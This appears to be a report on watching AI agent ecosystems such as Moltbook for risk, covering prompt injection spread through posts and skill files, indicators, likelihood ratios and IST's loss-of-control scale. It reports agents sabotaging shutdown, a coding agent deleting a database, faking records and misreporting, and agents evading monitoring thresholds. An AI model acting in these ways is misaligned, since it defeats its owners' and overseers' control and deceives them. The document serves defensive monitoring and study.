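# Monitoring the risks of AI agent ecosystems and revising threat assessments

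## AI agent ecosystems and the programmes that watch them

An AI agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents that have different owners and that read and act on one another's output through shared platforms, tools or markets. A watch programme continually collects and assesses evidence on such an ecosystem and reports changes in risk. Some of the risks are old, such as fraud, spam and stolen passwords. Less familiar risks are that agents will steer other agents, copy themselves or escape their owners' supervision. Much of the public evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and from OpenClaw, the software that runs most of its agents.

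### Agents, skill files and heartbeats

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text) combined with software that turns its output into actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that a system must have to meet their definition of an agent. The model plans a step, the software carries it out using the agent's tools, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats. They use "plans" as shorthand for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

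OpenClaw is a free, open-source program of this kind. It runs on the owner's machine, takes instructions through a messaging app and passes the text to a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The owner can also give it access to email, a calendar and files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the program as Warelay in November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. In February he joined OpenAI and announced a foundation to look after the software. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

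Much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is stored in plain text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists the main ones as SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. Owners use them to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and to keep some continuity between sessions. Owners vary in how closely they direct their agents through these files. A skill is an additional folder of written instructions for one job, and outsiders can write and share skills.

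An agent joins Moltbook by following the site's skill file. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* describes the procedure in the site's first days. The agent sends a name and a description to the site's API (application programming interface, a set of commands that lets one program operate another). The site returns a link and a key, which works like a password. The owner opens the link and posts a code on X to claim the account. The agent then posts, comments and votes through the API.

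The agent is active on Moltbook only during its visits. A timer called the heartbeat wakes it at intervals (Moltbook's developers recommend every 30 minutes), and the agent checks for replies, reads the feed, perhaps comments or votes, and stops. So an account can stay busy for weeks while its owner does nothing, although the owner may have chosen every subject it writes about.

The heartbeat also means that the agent reads text from strangers many times a day. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a post or a web page, so that the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. This is possible because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text both reach the model through the same channel, as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

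The problem is worse on a network of agents because, as Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook*, one agent's output is another agent's input, so a single planted instruction could spread from account to account. An attacker who succeeds also gains whatever access the agent already had, which may include an inbox. Attackers can also use skill files, and Tran cites researchers who found malware in hundreds of OpenClaw skills. Even Moltbook's own skill file was unsigned when Spinner and Illingworth examined it, so an agent could not verify cryptographically who wrote it or whether anyone had since altered it.

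### Moltbook from January to October 2026

Matt Schlicht, who ran an AI shopping company, built Moltbook in a weekend by prompting an AI system to write the code, and opened it on 28 January. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with topical forums called submolts and a karma score that rises with upvotes. People may read it, but only agents are meant to post.

Registrations rose very fast and then nearly stopped. Spinner and Illingworth report 30,000 agents after 48 hours and 147,000 after 72. The site's counter had passed 1.6 million by 5 February, according to Fortune (2026), and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, record 2.6 million on 12 February. The site has gained only about 300,000 more in the seven and a half months since. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds a burst of activity in the second week and then a decline. Tens of thousands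 of accounts were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds stayed active for three months or more.

On 31 January, in the middle of the rush to Moltbook, 404 Media reported that an exposed database would let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline for a time, fixed the flaw and reset every key. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, had also got in, and the firm's Gal Nagli told Fortune that he could read private messages between agents and edit any existing post. His access makes the earliest posts, the ones that made Moltbook famous, weaker evidence, though it does not prove that anybody else tampered with the site.

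Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and that Moltbook's team would join its Superintelligence Labs. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah, who said that existing users could stay for now and valued the site as a registry that ties agents to their human owners.

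That registry covers only a small share of the site's agents. When the Brazilian magazine Exame checked on 1 October for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the site claimed 2.92 million registered agents but listed only 214,000, or 7.3 per cent, as verified and linked to a person. Exame also sampled 24,538 posts from Moltbook's whole life, and the results show that descriptions of the site from February are out of date. The ten busiest accounts wrote 6 per cent of the sampled posts in the viral phase and 52 per cent between June and September. Posts with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, while posts on security and permissions doubled to 13.8 per cent. The sharpest change came from June onwards, months after the sale, and Exame does not attribute it to Meta.

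### The watch cycle

A watch programme repeats six steps: collect, screen, attribute, assess, report and revise. Before the first round, it lists its indicators, which are observable signs that a threat is more likely, such as agents sending their keys to an address they found in a post.

In a hypothetical case, an account called harbour_lamp posts a "reliability tip" in Moltbook's general forum, urging other agents to send a copy of their keys to an outside address so that their memories will survive a reset. The post receives forty comments within an hour.

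Monitoring starts with collecting posts. A program queries the API at set times, stores each new post with its author, forum and time, and discards repeats. The monitoring programme needs its own copy because the original may change or vanish. Spinner's small monitoring agent, MoltbookLurker, worked in roughly this way. It fetched the newest and most popular posts, removed duplicates and kept those from the last 24 hours. Unlike a collector that only reads, it also slightly altered what it was observing, because it upvoted every post it cited and published its summaries on Moltbook.

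Screening reduces the stored posts to a number that people can check. A filter finds a mention of keys close to an outside address in harbour_lamp's post and raises an alert, meaning an item that nobody has yet confirmed. A reviewer then reads the whole post to make sure that it is not a warning about key theft, which would contain much the same words. MoltbookLurker analysed only the first 500 characters of each post, and Exame classified its sample by those characters and the title, so either method could have missed harbour_lamp's post if the request for keys came after that point.

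Attribution means finding out whether an autonomous agent, a fixed script or a human operator was responsible for an account's activity, and who owns the account. For example, a reviewer might find one account's tip repeated word for word under ten other names, with the posts exactly four minutes apart. That suggests a script and a single operator, but the reviewer still doesn't know who the operator is.

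The analysts now assess whether there was uptake, meaning that an agent acted on a harmful instruction it had read. Three of the forty comments read "done, thanks", but a language model can write that without having sent anything, and nobody has seen a key leave a machine. The request alone is therefore not an indication, the term for evidence that an indicator has appeared. The programme writes a threat assessment, a dated judgement of what could cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm is, and how confident the assessor is. The first risk rating of Moltbook was a judgement of this sort. For harbour_lamp, the programme might judge, with low confidence, that more attempts are likely and that any owner whose agent complies would suffer serious harm.

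Each group of readers gets a different version of the report. Moltbook's staff get the account names so they can remove the posts, and owners get advice on protecting their keys. The public version describes the tip without reproducing it, because agents also read public reports. If the case meets the programme's standard of evidence, it is counted as one incident rather than eleven.

Ten days later the operator comes forward. She is a security student who set up the address to see how many agents would answer, and according to her logs, none did. The alarm was false because the analysts had mistaken her test for a threat. They revise the assessment under a new date, give the reason and keep the old version beside it. They have also learned a little about uptake, though the evidence covers only one clumsy tip on one afternoon.

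### Who can see what

The invented case depended on the student's logs, which no outsider could have read. Programmes that monitor real agents have the same difficulty, and each has a different part of the evidence.

Meta, which owns Moltbook, has the fullest view of traffic on the site, but it may not know what an agent's owner told the agent to do. Wiz's discovery showed that in February Moltbook's database held keys, private messages and tens of thousands of email addresses as well as the posts. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that an agent's configuration files are on its owner's machine and cannot be accessed from Moltbook. Moltbook also does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post, according to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026).

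The developer that runs the underlying model is, in principle, better placed for that. When an agent uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the agent's instructions, the posts it has read and its draft replies together. But the developer sees only its own customers' agents, so it loses track of an agent whose owner switches to a competitor's model and can't observe one that runs on a downloaded model. How much of this material the developer may inspect or keep also depends on contracts and privacy rules.

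Outside researchers work mainly from the public API. The Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public dataset, has gathered posts this way without intervening on the site. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses 100 days of the archive, ending on 6 May, with 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments by 179,062 agents. The platform's own count was over 13 million comments when it was sold, two months before that cut-off, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Duplicates may explain some of the gap, but the archive probably lacks most of the comments. Moltbook also restricted its API after 10 February, which further reduced what researchers could observe.

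Even a complete copy of Moltbook's posts and comments would leave out most registered accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, roughly one for every sixteen registrations. Some of the other accounts may be abandoned, and some may never have been used, since anyone can automate registration (Wiz traced the accounts of early February to about 17,000 owners). An agent that reads but never posts looks the same from outside as an unused account. The feed can also miss harm that happens off the site, such as when an agent reads a planted instruction on Moltbook and then forwards its owner's email.

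Government institutes have no special access to agent ecosystems. They can query the public API like anyone else, ask companies for information or commission research. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their study for a government department, based their account of how businesses use agents on consultations with industry and call it a snapshot as of mid-2026. They found that businesses rarely connect agents to one another by design; the free-roaming agents belong mostly to consumers, whose use no compliance department oversees. The Loss of Control Observatory has taken another approach since late 2025, counting reported incidents wherever they occur.

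### Watching a population and testing a model

AI developers also test models before release, and these tests can establish things that no watch programme can. The testers know exactly which model they have, choose what it reads, and can repeat a case with one detail changed to find the cause of a failure. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to detect change without that control, using a "standing instrument" that sampled Moltbook's feed repeatedly over two months. It could detect changes in, for instance, how concentrated the vocabulary was. But nobody controlled which agents took part, what their owners had told them or what they had read, so the measurements alone could not show what caused a shift.

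Agent ecosystems are still worth monitoring because some failures arise only when agents interact. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so every agent may pass its own test and the group may still go wrong. They add that when many agents share one specification, a single flaw appears in all of them at once. In their view, evaluation must continue throughout a system's life as well as take place at deployment. A laboratory can test before release whether a model obeys a planted instruction under given conditions. Finding out whether people are planting such instructions this week, and whether any agents are obeying them, requires monitoring after release, because owners have since swapped models and edited files, and new posts have appeared.

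## Choosing what to measure

Anyone with access to Moltbook's API can count its posts, comments, votes and accounts, and compute hundreds of other numbers from them. Few of those numbers are relevant to any danger. The people running a monitoring programme therefore choose a threat first, such as the theft of agents' keys, and then work out what they would expect to see if that threat were real.

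### Indicators, indications, metrics and forecasts

The idea of an indicator, a sign of danger chosen in advance, comes from military intelligence. HSToday, a site that covers US homeland security, quotes a 2001 lexicon from the Joint Military Intelligence College that defines an indicator as a "generalized, theoretical statement" of a step an adversary would take to prepare an attack. The statement is theoretical because analysts write it before anyone has seen the step happen. For example, "agents send their keys to an address they found in a post" is an indicator, and a server log of one agent doing so is an indication.

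People who work in computer security use the word *indicator* more loosely than warning analysts do. The glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, includes signs that an attacker may already have broken in. A security engineer can therefore call a trace of last month's break-in an indicator, while a warning analyst would call it an indication.

A metric is a quantity computed the same way each time, such as posts per day. The programme turns a metric into an indicator by recording which threat it relates to and what value would count as a sign of that threat, for example "ten accounts post the same request for keys within an hour".

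A forecast gives a probability that an event will happen by a stated date, such as a 20 per cent chance that a hundred owners will lose keys through Moltbook before the end of the year. Forecasters use indications along with much other evidence, and they can read every indicator correctly but still get the forecast wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

A good indicator appears often when the threat is real and seldom when it is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

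likelihood ratio = P(sign appears, if the threat is real) ÷ P(sign appears, if it is not)

If the ratio is 1, the sign is equally common either way and seeing it should change nobody's mind.

Suppose the threat is an organised campaign to steal agents' keys on a forum, and the programme puts the chance of a campaign in any given week at 10 per cent. The programme is considering two signs of a campaign. The first is that its filter finds a post that mentions keys close to an outside address. The second is that ten accounts post the same request within an hour. The figures below are invented.

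| Sign | Weeks with a campaign | Weeks without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a campaign if the sign appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post mentions keys near an outside address | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Ten accounts post the same request within an hour | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% | 6% |

The analyst uses odds to calculate the last two columns. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 9, or 69 per cent, while multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 14 per cent. When a sign does not appear, the analyst instead multiplies by a ratio that compares how often the sign is missing in each kind of week.

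Posts mention keys in nine out of ten campaigns, but also in most ordinary weeks, because people share setup advice and warnings about theft. A mention is therefore very weak evidence of a campaign. Finding no mention is more useful because it lowers the chance of a campaign to 3 per cent.

If both signs appear in the same week, the ratio stays at 20. Ten copies of a request for keys already include a post that mentions keys, so the weaker sign adds no evidence, and multiplying 20 by 1.5 to get 30 would count the same evidence twice. Analysts can multiply ratios only when the signs are independent, meaning that the appearance of one does not make the other more likely, both in weeks with a campaign and in weeks without.

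### Four practical tests

An indicator with a high ratio can still be useless. The programme must be able to collect it, which rules out anything recorded only on owners' machines unless the owners cooperate. It should also appear early enough before the harm for someone to respond. A sign that appears an hour before a theft doesn't help a programme that reads the forum once a day.

The sign should also be hard to fake or suppress. If a prankster can produce it at will, it will appear more often in harmless weeks, and if an attacker can suppress it, it will appear less often in dangerous ones. Both lower the likelihood ratio towards 1.

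Finally, someone should be ready to act on each indicator. The programme can write down who would receive the warning and what that person would do differently. If the warning wouldn't change what Moltbook's staff do, the indicator may still interest a researcher, but it doesn't belong in a warning system.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has drawn up a list of indicators for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The list is based on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis exercises.

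The method Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use, called indications and warning, goes back to the early Cold War, when US analysts looked for troop deployments and build-ups of equipment that would precede an attack. Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, proposed using it against cyber attacks because NATO agencies and governments were unhappy that they mostly reacted after attacks had happened. The method suits threats that require predictable preparations, such as an invasion, for which an army first has to move troops and fuel. Nobody knows whether loss of control would begin with equally predictable steps, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that it may come about in ways no one has foreseen.

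The table lists the seven indicators in IST's framework. The last column, which is not part of the framework, is a judgement based on who holds which records.

| Indicator | What it covers | Signs to look for | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment | Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces, invented rationales | Model developer |
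| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AI systems to escape controls | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the target is | Model developer, sometimes the platform |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user | Model developer |
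| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, return to old behaviour after a safety update | Owner, model developer |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking tools, access, data or human help beyond what the owner allowed | Unusual API calls, network connections or permission requests | Owner, service provider |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Good results in training, failures or harmful shortcuts in new settings | Model developer, owner |
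| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment during deployment | Unlogged model changes, unexpected changes in parameters | Model developer |

A group that sees only Moltbook's public feed could collect very little of this. The list also mostly concerns single systems. Manipulation includes coordination between AI systems, and one form of deception includes misleading outputs from several instances of a model, but none of the seven covers a planted instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

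Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Some of their examples are much better evidence than others. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, which is plainly relevant to whether people can stop an AI system. But they also count security flaws, found in about 12 per cent of some 7,700 AI-generated code files, as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers write insecure code too, and so would a coding model that never resisted anyone's control, so the likelihood ratio of that evidence must be close to 1.

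IST gives no likelihood ratios, and they would be hard to estimate. No loss of control, as IST defines it, has happened yet, so nobody can count how often scheming came before one. Companies could more easily find out how often each sign appears in ordinary use by checking their own logs. A sign that appears in thousands of harmless deployments every day cannot have a high ratio, however often people think it would precede a loss of control.

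### Testing IST's warning levels

IST combines the indicators in a scale that runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, Medium | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or there are isolated production incidents; behaviour in deployment stays sporadic |
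| 3, High | Multiple production incidents follow a consistent pattern across deployments or uses; two or more indicators occur in one system or context; earlier anomalies become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems actively undermine safety mechanisms |
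| 5, Emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects that cascade through other systems or critical infrastructure |

The choice between Level 2 and Level 3 can depend on whether production incidents are "isolated" or "multiple", and IST attaches no number to either word. Suppose three owners report in the same month that their agents rented server space without permission, and all three agents run the same model with the same skill file. Under the published wording, one assessor could call this a single fault that surfaced three times and choose Level 2, while another could see a consistent pattern across three deployments and choose Level 3.

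Levels 1 and 2 also overlap. If five laboratories find the same behaviour in experiments but nobody has seen it in a product, the case fits Level 1 because the evidence exists only in research, and Level 2 because several findings point to the same indicator.

A real case shows a bigger problem at Level 4 of the scale. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, generated more than 4,000 fake user records to cover the loss and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this behaviour, namely deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the case also involved concealment and measurable harm. It meets the first part of the Level 4 description except for widespread incidents, so its rating depends on whether the semicolons there mean "and" or "or".

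Verma suggests a different test in the *Q&A* (2026) about the framework from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), where she explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The Replit case was soon under control, so by her test it stays below Level 4. IST's own practice is hard to reconcile with the published conditions, since its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts a group of 2026 incidents at Level 2 while naming five converging behaviours in them.

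A programme borrowing the scale could add counting rules. It might define "multiple" as three or more incidents within 90 days, with the same indicator, from at least three owners and two models. The server example would then not qualify, because all the owners' agents ran one model. Any such numbers are partly arbitrary, and a programme would probably need to adjust them as the number of agents grew, but two assessors with the same file would reach the same level. The 90-day limit would also allow a rating to fall again. IST sets no date after which an old incident stops counting, so on a literal reading its level could only rise.

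IST's looser wording has some merit. IST wrote it for policymakers, who need to know roughly how worried to be, and compares it with Britain's terrorism threat levels, which are also expressed in words. IST takes no position on which level applies today. Broad descriptions are good enough for explaining a danger, but a programme that publishes and revises ratings needs rules that other people can apply.

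### Counting the tools that agents can use

IST's indicators describe how AI systems behave. A programme can also track what agents have the means to do, which may change before their behaviour does. For example, an agent with no way to make a payment cannot send money to a thief, whatever instructions it reads.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed these means by examining servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, for example for reading a calendar or sending an email. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 genuine servers. These offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

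A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). It also separated servers that give access to a restricted environment, such as one company's API, from those that give access to a general one, such as the whole web. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer.

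Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months, and general-purpose tools from 41 to 50 per cent. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of all tools and about 90 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools supported jobs with medium stakes, such as systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more of them than expected from the overall pattern. The share of new servers that showed signs of being built with AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

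The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also reports that the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments mostly kept pace with everything else. A regulator might still worry about the absolute number, but an analyst looking for evidence of a turn towards finance would need to see payments' share of the total go up.

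Tool counts can give early notice of features that AI companies later add to their products. Stein's data include an unofficial Google Calendar server from December 2024, four months before Anthropic put a calendar tool into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. This is a single example, and he does not report how many early tools were never followed by a similar feature from a major company.

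The study's main weakness is that it measures downloads, and an agent may never use what its owner has installed. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, to download figures, and he treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures omit companies' private tools and the connectors built into chatbots. The sorting was also imperfect. Human reviewers agreed with 81 per cent of the model's labels for perception, reasoning and action, and with 72 per cent of its labels for general or restricted access. The geographical result is uncertain too, because the paper puts the US share of downloads at about 50 per cent in most of the text but at 57 per cent in its conclusion.

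As general-purpose tools spread, a list of tools will also reveal less about what agents are doing. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but one that controls a web browser could be used to book a train or empty a bank account. Stein suggests tracking skills instead, because they describe particular jobs. OpenClaw agents run on skill files, so the suggestion applies directly to Moltbook.

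For payments, Stein proposes that regulators track four things:

- agents' share of all transactions
- how far agents' transactions concentrate in particular markets or periods
- whether many agents make the same moves together
- early signs of stress in payment systems or markets that agents have caused

All four are closer to actual harm than a count of servers. If thousands of agents withdrew money at once, for instance, the correlation would show up in bank records. But only banks and payment companies hold those records, and they would first have to tell an agent's transaction from a person's. Stein does not say what level of any of these numbers should cause alarm, and calls for models of each sector to work it out.

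### Published thresholds and hidden ones

A threshold creates a new problem once other people know about it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) as part of a plan for supervising large networks of agents. They argue that very general abilities might first emerge from many specialised agents working together, and that testing each agent separately could miss them. They propose that agents trade services inside a controlled market whose operators continuously track transactions, dependencies and the use of computing resources.

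The operators would define key risk indicators for the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues give examples of what might trigger intervention, including a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and a high rate of new tool creation. Each trigger would have a response attached. The operators might start by slowing down particular agents or raising their transaction costs, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until someone had explained the anomaly. This meets the requirement that someone should act on an indicator, but it assumes an operator with power over the whole market, which nobody has over agents on the open internet.

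Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn where fixed thresholds lie and stay just below them, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The problem can arise even with less capable agents, because their human operators can read a published threshold. In the earlier example, thieves who learned that ten identical requests raise an alarm would post nine, or reword each one. If the sign then appeared in 4 per cent of campaign weeks instead of 40, its likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and an alarm would raise the chance of a campaign to only 18 per cent.

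They propose using hidden metrics that change over time. They compare this with financial audits, where a company knows that auditors will examine its books but not which entries they will pick. They also propose keeping details of the monitoring system from the agents in the market.

Keeping a metric secret prevents outsiders from checking it. If a programme announces that risk has risen from medium to high without explaining why, readers cannot tell whether the judgement is sound, mistaken, or the result of someone moving a threshold to get the answer they wanted. Changing the metrics also makes trends harder to interpret. If alerts double in the month after a change, even the programme's own analysts may not know whether the agents or the measurements caused the increase, unless they run the old metric alongside the new one for a while.

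Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to oversee such markets, and those bodies could inspect hidden metrics on the public's behalf. A small research group is unlikely to have an inspector, but it could publish the threat and the kind of evidence it uses, and withhold only the exact threshold and the sample of accounts it checks. When it adopts a threshold, it could also publish a hash of the rule, a short code computed from the rule's text. After retiring the rule, it would release the text so that anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the rule, though readers would still have to take the current rating on trust.

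### Five candidates for an agent forum

Suppose a programme monitors a forum like Moltbook for just one threat, which is that strangers will get agents to hand over their owners' keys or files. The programme is considering five indicators. The ratios in the table are rough guesses to show the reasoning, since nobody has measured them.

| Candidate | Likelihood ratio | Can the programme collect it? | Does it come before the harm? | Is it hard to fake? | Would someone act on it? |
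|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | About 1 | Yes | Not reliably | No | No |
| Upvotes | About 1 | Yes | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Average sentiment | About 1, perhaps lower | Yes | Not reliably | No | No |
| Malicious skill files | About 5, if well defined | Yes, in public registries | Yes | Fairly | Yes, the registry can remove them |
| Confirmed uptake | 100 or more | Seldom | Only for later victims | Yes | Yes, owners can replace their keys |

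The number of registered accounts is the easiest measure to collect, but it is almost useless to the programme because scripts can inflate it whether or not there are thieves on the site. A script that controls many accounts can also inflate upvotes by voting with all of them.

Average sentiment could even mislead assessors. The invented harbour_lamp post was a friendly "reliability tip", while an honest warning about key theft would sound alarmed. A sentiment classifier would therefore score the attack as positive and the warning as negative. Moltbook's first assessors nevertheless relied on sentiment and upvotes.

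Malicious skill files are more promising, but the programme has to define the indicator carefully. Some OpenClaw skills already contain malware, so "at least one malicious skill exists" is true every week and has a ratio of 1. A better indicator would be a newly confirmed malicious skill that more than a hundred agents have downloaded. A file has to be available before an agent can install it, so the registry has a chance to remove it first. As in Stein's study, downloads don't prove use, so the indicator is still a sign of exposure.

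Confirmed uptake has by far the highest ratio because it is almost the threat itself. It therefore comes too late to help the first victim, though a quick warning could protect everyone else. It is also the hardest to collect, because the programme would need logs from the owner, the model's developer or the service that received the keys.

The programme should not choose indicators by adding up points across the columns, because an indicator with a ratio of 1 is worthless for this threat however well it does elsewhere. It should therefore drop registered accounts, upvotes and sentiment from its warning list, even if it keeps recording them for other purposes. It should track malicious skills for early warning and seek out owners who will share logs, to have some chance of confirming uptake. For both malicious skills and uptake, it should write down a threshold and the name of the person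 to call.

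## From alarming text to actual harm

Confirmed uptake is the best evidence that thieves are getting keys out of agents, but few outsiders can collect it. Most published assessments of Moltbook therefore rely on the content of its posts and comments. After reading thousands of alarming posts, an assessor can easily mistake what somebody wrote for what agents are doing, and some of the most repeated claims about Moltbook depend on that mistake.

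### Four rungs

A planted instruction does damage only if four things happen, and each needs its own evidence. Someone posts harmful text, agents read it (exposure), an agent does what the text asks (uptake), and somebody then loses something, such as a key, money or private files (harm).

| Rung | Evidence that establishes it | Weaker evidence that assessors may use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | A stored copy, and a reader who confirms that it asks for something harmful | A match with a list of keywords |
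| Exposure | A server's or agent's log showing that the agent fetched the post | Upvotes, comment counts, registered accounts |
| Uptake | A log of the agent's actions, a record at the service it contacted, or a controlled test | A reply such as "done, thanks" |
| Harm | An owner's confirmed loss, traced back to the instruction | A list of what the agent could have reached |

In the invented harbour_lamp case, the post existed, and forty comments suggested that some accounts had read it. The student's logs showed no accounts acting on it, and so no harm.

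The rungs matter because the number of victims depends on all of them:

expected victims = readings × P(agent complies, if it reads) × P(owner suffers a loss, if the agent complies)

Suppose 500 harmful posts are each read by 20 agents, for a total of 10,000 readings. If one reading in 100 leads an agent to comply, and one compliance in ten harms the agent's owner, about ten owners are harmed. If only one reading in 10,000 leads to compliance, the expected number of harmed owners is 0.1. The number of posts is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to estimate the harm.

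*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) includes a case study of what an attacker needs to succeed on Moltbook. The attacker first needs upvotes from other agents, because upvotes make a post visible. Success then depends on how much data or currency the attack yields per agent that reads the post. That yield depends on what share of readers act on the post and how much harm results when they do, and nobody can estimate it from the post's wording.

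Some harm involves no alarming text. Anyone who found Moltbook's exposed database in January could have taken an agent's key without posting anything, so a low count of harmful posts would not show that the site was safe.

### Simula's "critical" rating

Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, issued the first risk rating of Moltbook three days after the site opened. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, they analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the 72 hours between 28 and 31 January. They found injection attempts in 506 posts (2.6 per cent) and rated the overall risk "CRITICAL", requiring immediate intervention.

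The overall rating is based on nine separate ratings. The last column below shows a judgement of how far the evidence for each one goes from alarming text towards actual harm.

| Risk | Simula's rating | What the report counts | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | 506 posts | Posting |
| API command injection | Critical | 28 comments | Posting |
| Social engineering | Critical | 21 matches with manipulative wording | Posting |
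| Harmful content | Critical | 7 or more offensive names and manifestos | Posting, with upvotes as a weak hint of exposure |
| Cryptocurrency and financial scams | High | 3,830 posts about cryptocurrency | Posting, for a small part of them |
| Spam | High | 800 or more items | Posting, which is itself a nuisance |
| Coordinated movements | High | 110 posts in one forum | Posting |
| Ideological content | Medium | 350 posts | Posting |
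| Data collection and phishing | Medium | 580 items | Posting |

None of the nine ratings is supported by evidence of uptake. Riegler and Gautam write that an agent that processed an injection post without safeguards could upvote a post, follow an account or send a command to Moltbook's API, but they do not report an agent that did so.

The report's severity rating for the injections is also doubtful. The most prolific account's posts asked agents to upvote and to follow another account. An agent that complied would have distorted the site's rankings, and perhaps helped a worse post get noticed later, but its owner would have lost very little. The report rates the phishing items two levels lower, although they asked for credentials and could have done owners far more harm.

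The evidence barely establishes that there was harmful text about cryptocurrency. The 3,830 posts were about cryptocurrency in general, and only 198 matched several patterns typical of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a coin and then sell it. The "high" rating for scams is accompanied by a count of conversations.

The manifestos illustrate why exposure is hard to measure. One, which called for a "total purge" of humanity, had a score of 65,306, and another post that Riegler and Gautam put in the same group had 315,446. Riegler and Gautam acknowledge that the votes could reflect wide engagement, manipulation or both. Because scripts can inflate votes, we cannot tell from the scores how many agents read either post.

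### A few accounts and a thin sample

A few accounts produced much of the worst material. One named after Adolf Hitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained API commands and accounted for 18 of the 21 manipulative matches. It had published only four posts and 24 comments. Without it, two of the four "critical" ratings would rest on eleven comments and three matches. Another account, thehackerman, posted 60 of the 506 injections, and all but one of its 60 were duplicates.

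Riegler and Gautam's own figures for the whole platform show how little of it they saw:

| | In the sample | On Moltbook at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 19,802 | 44,091 | 45% |
| Comments | 2,812 | 232,813 | 1.2% |
| Agents that had posted, against registered accounts | 8,827 | 1,489,468 | 0.6% |

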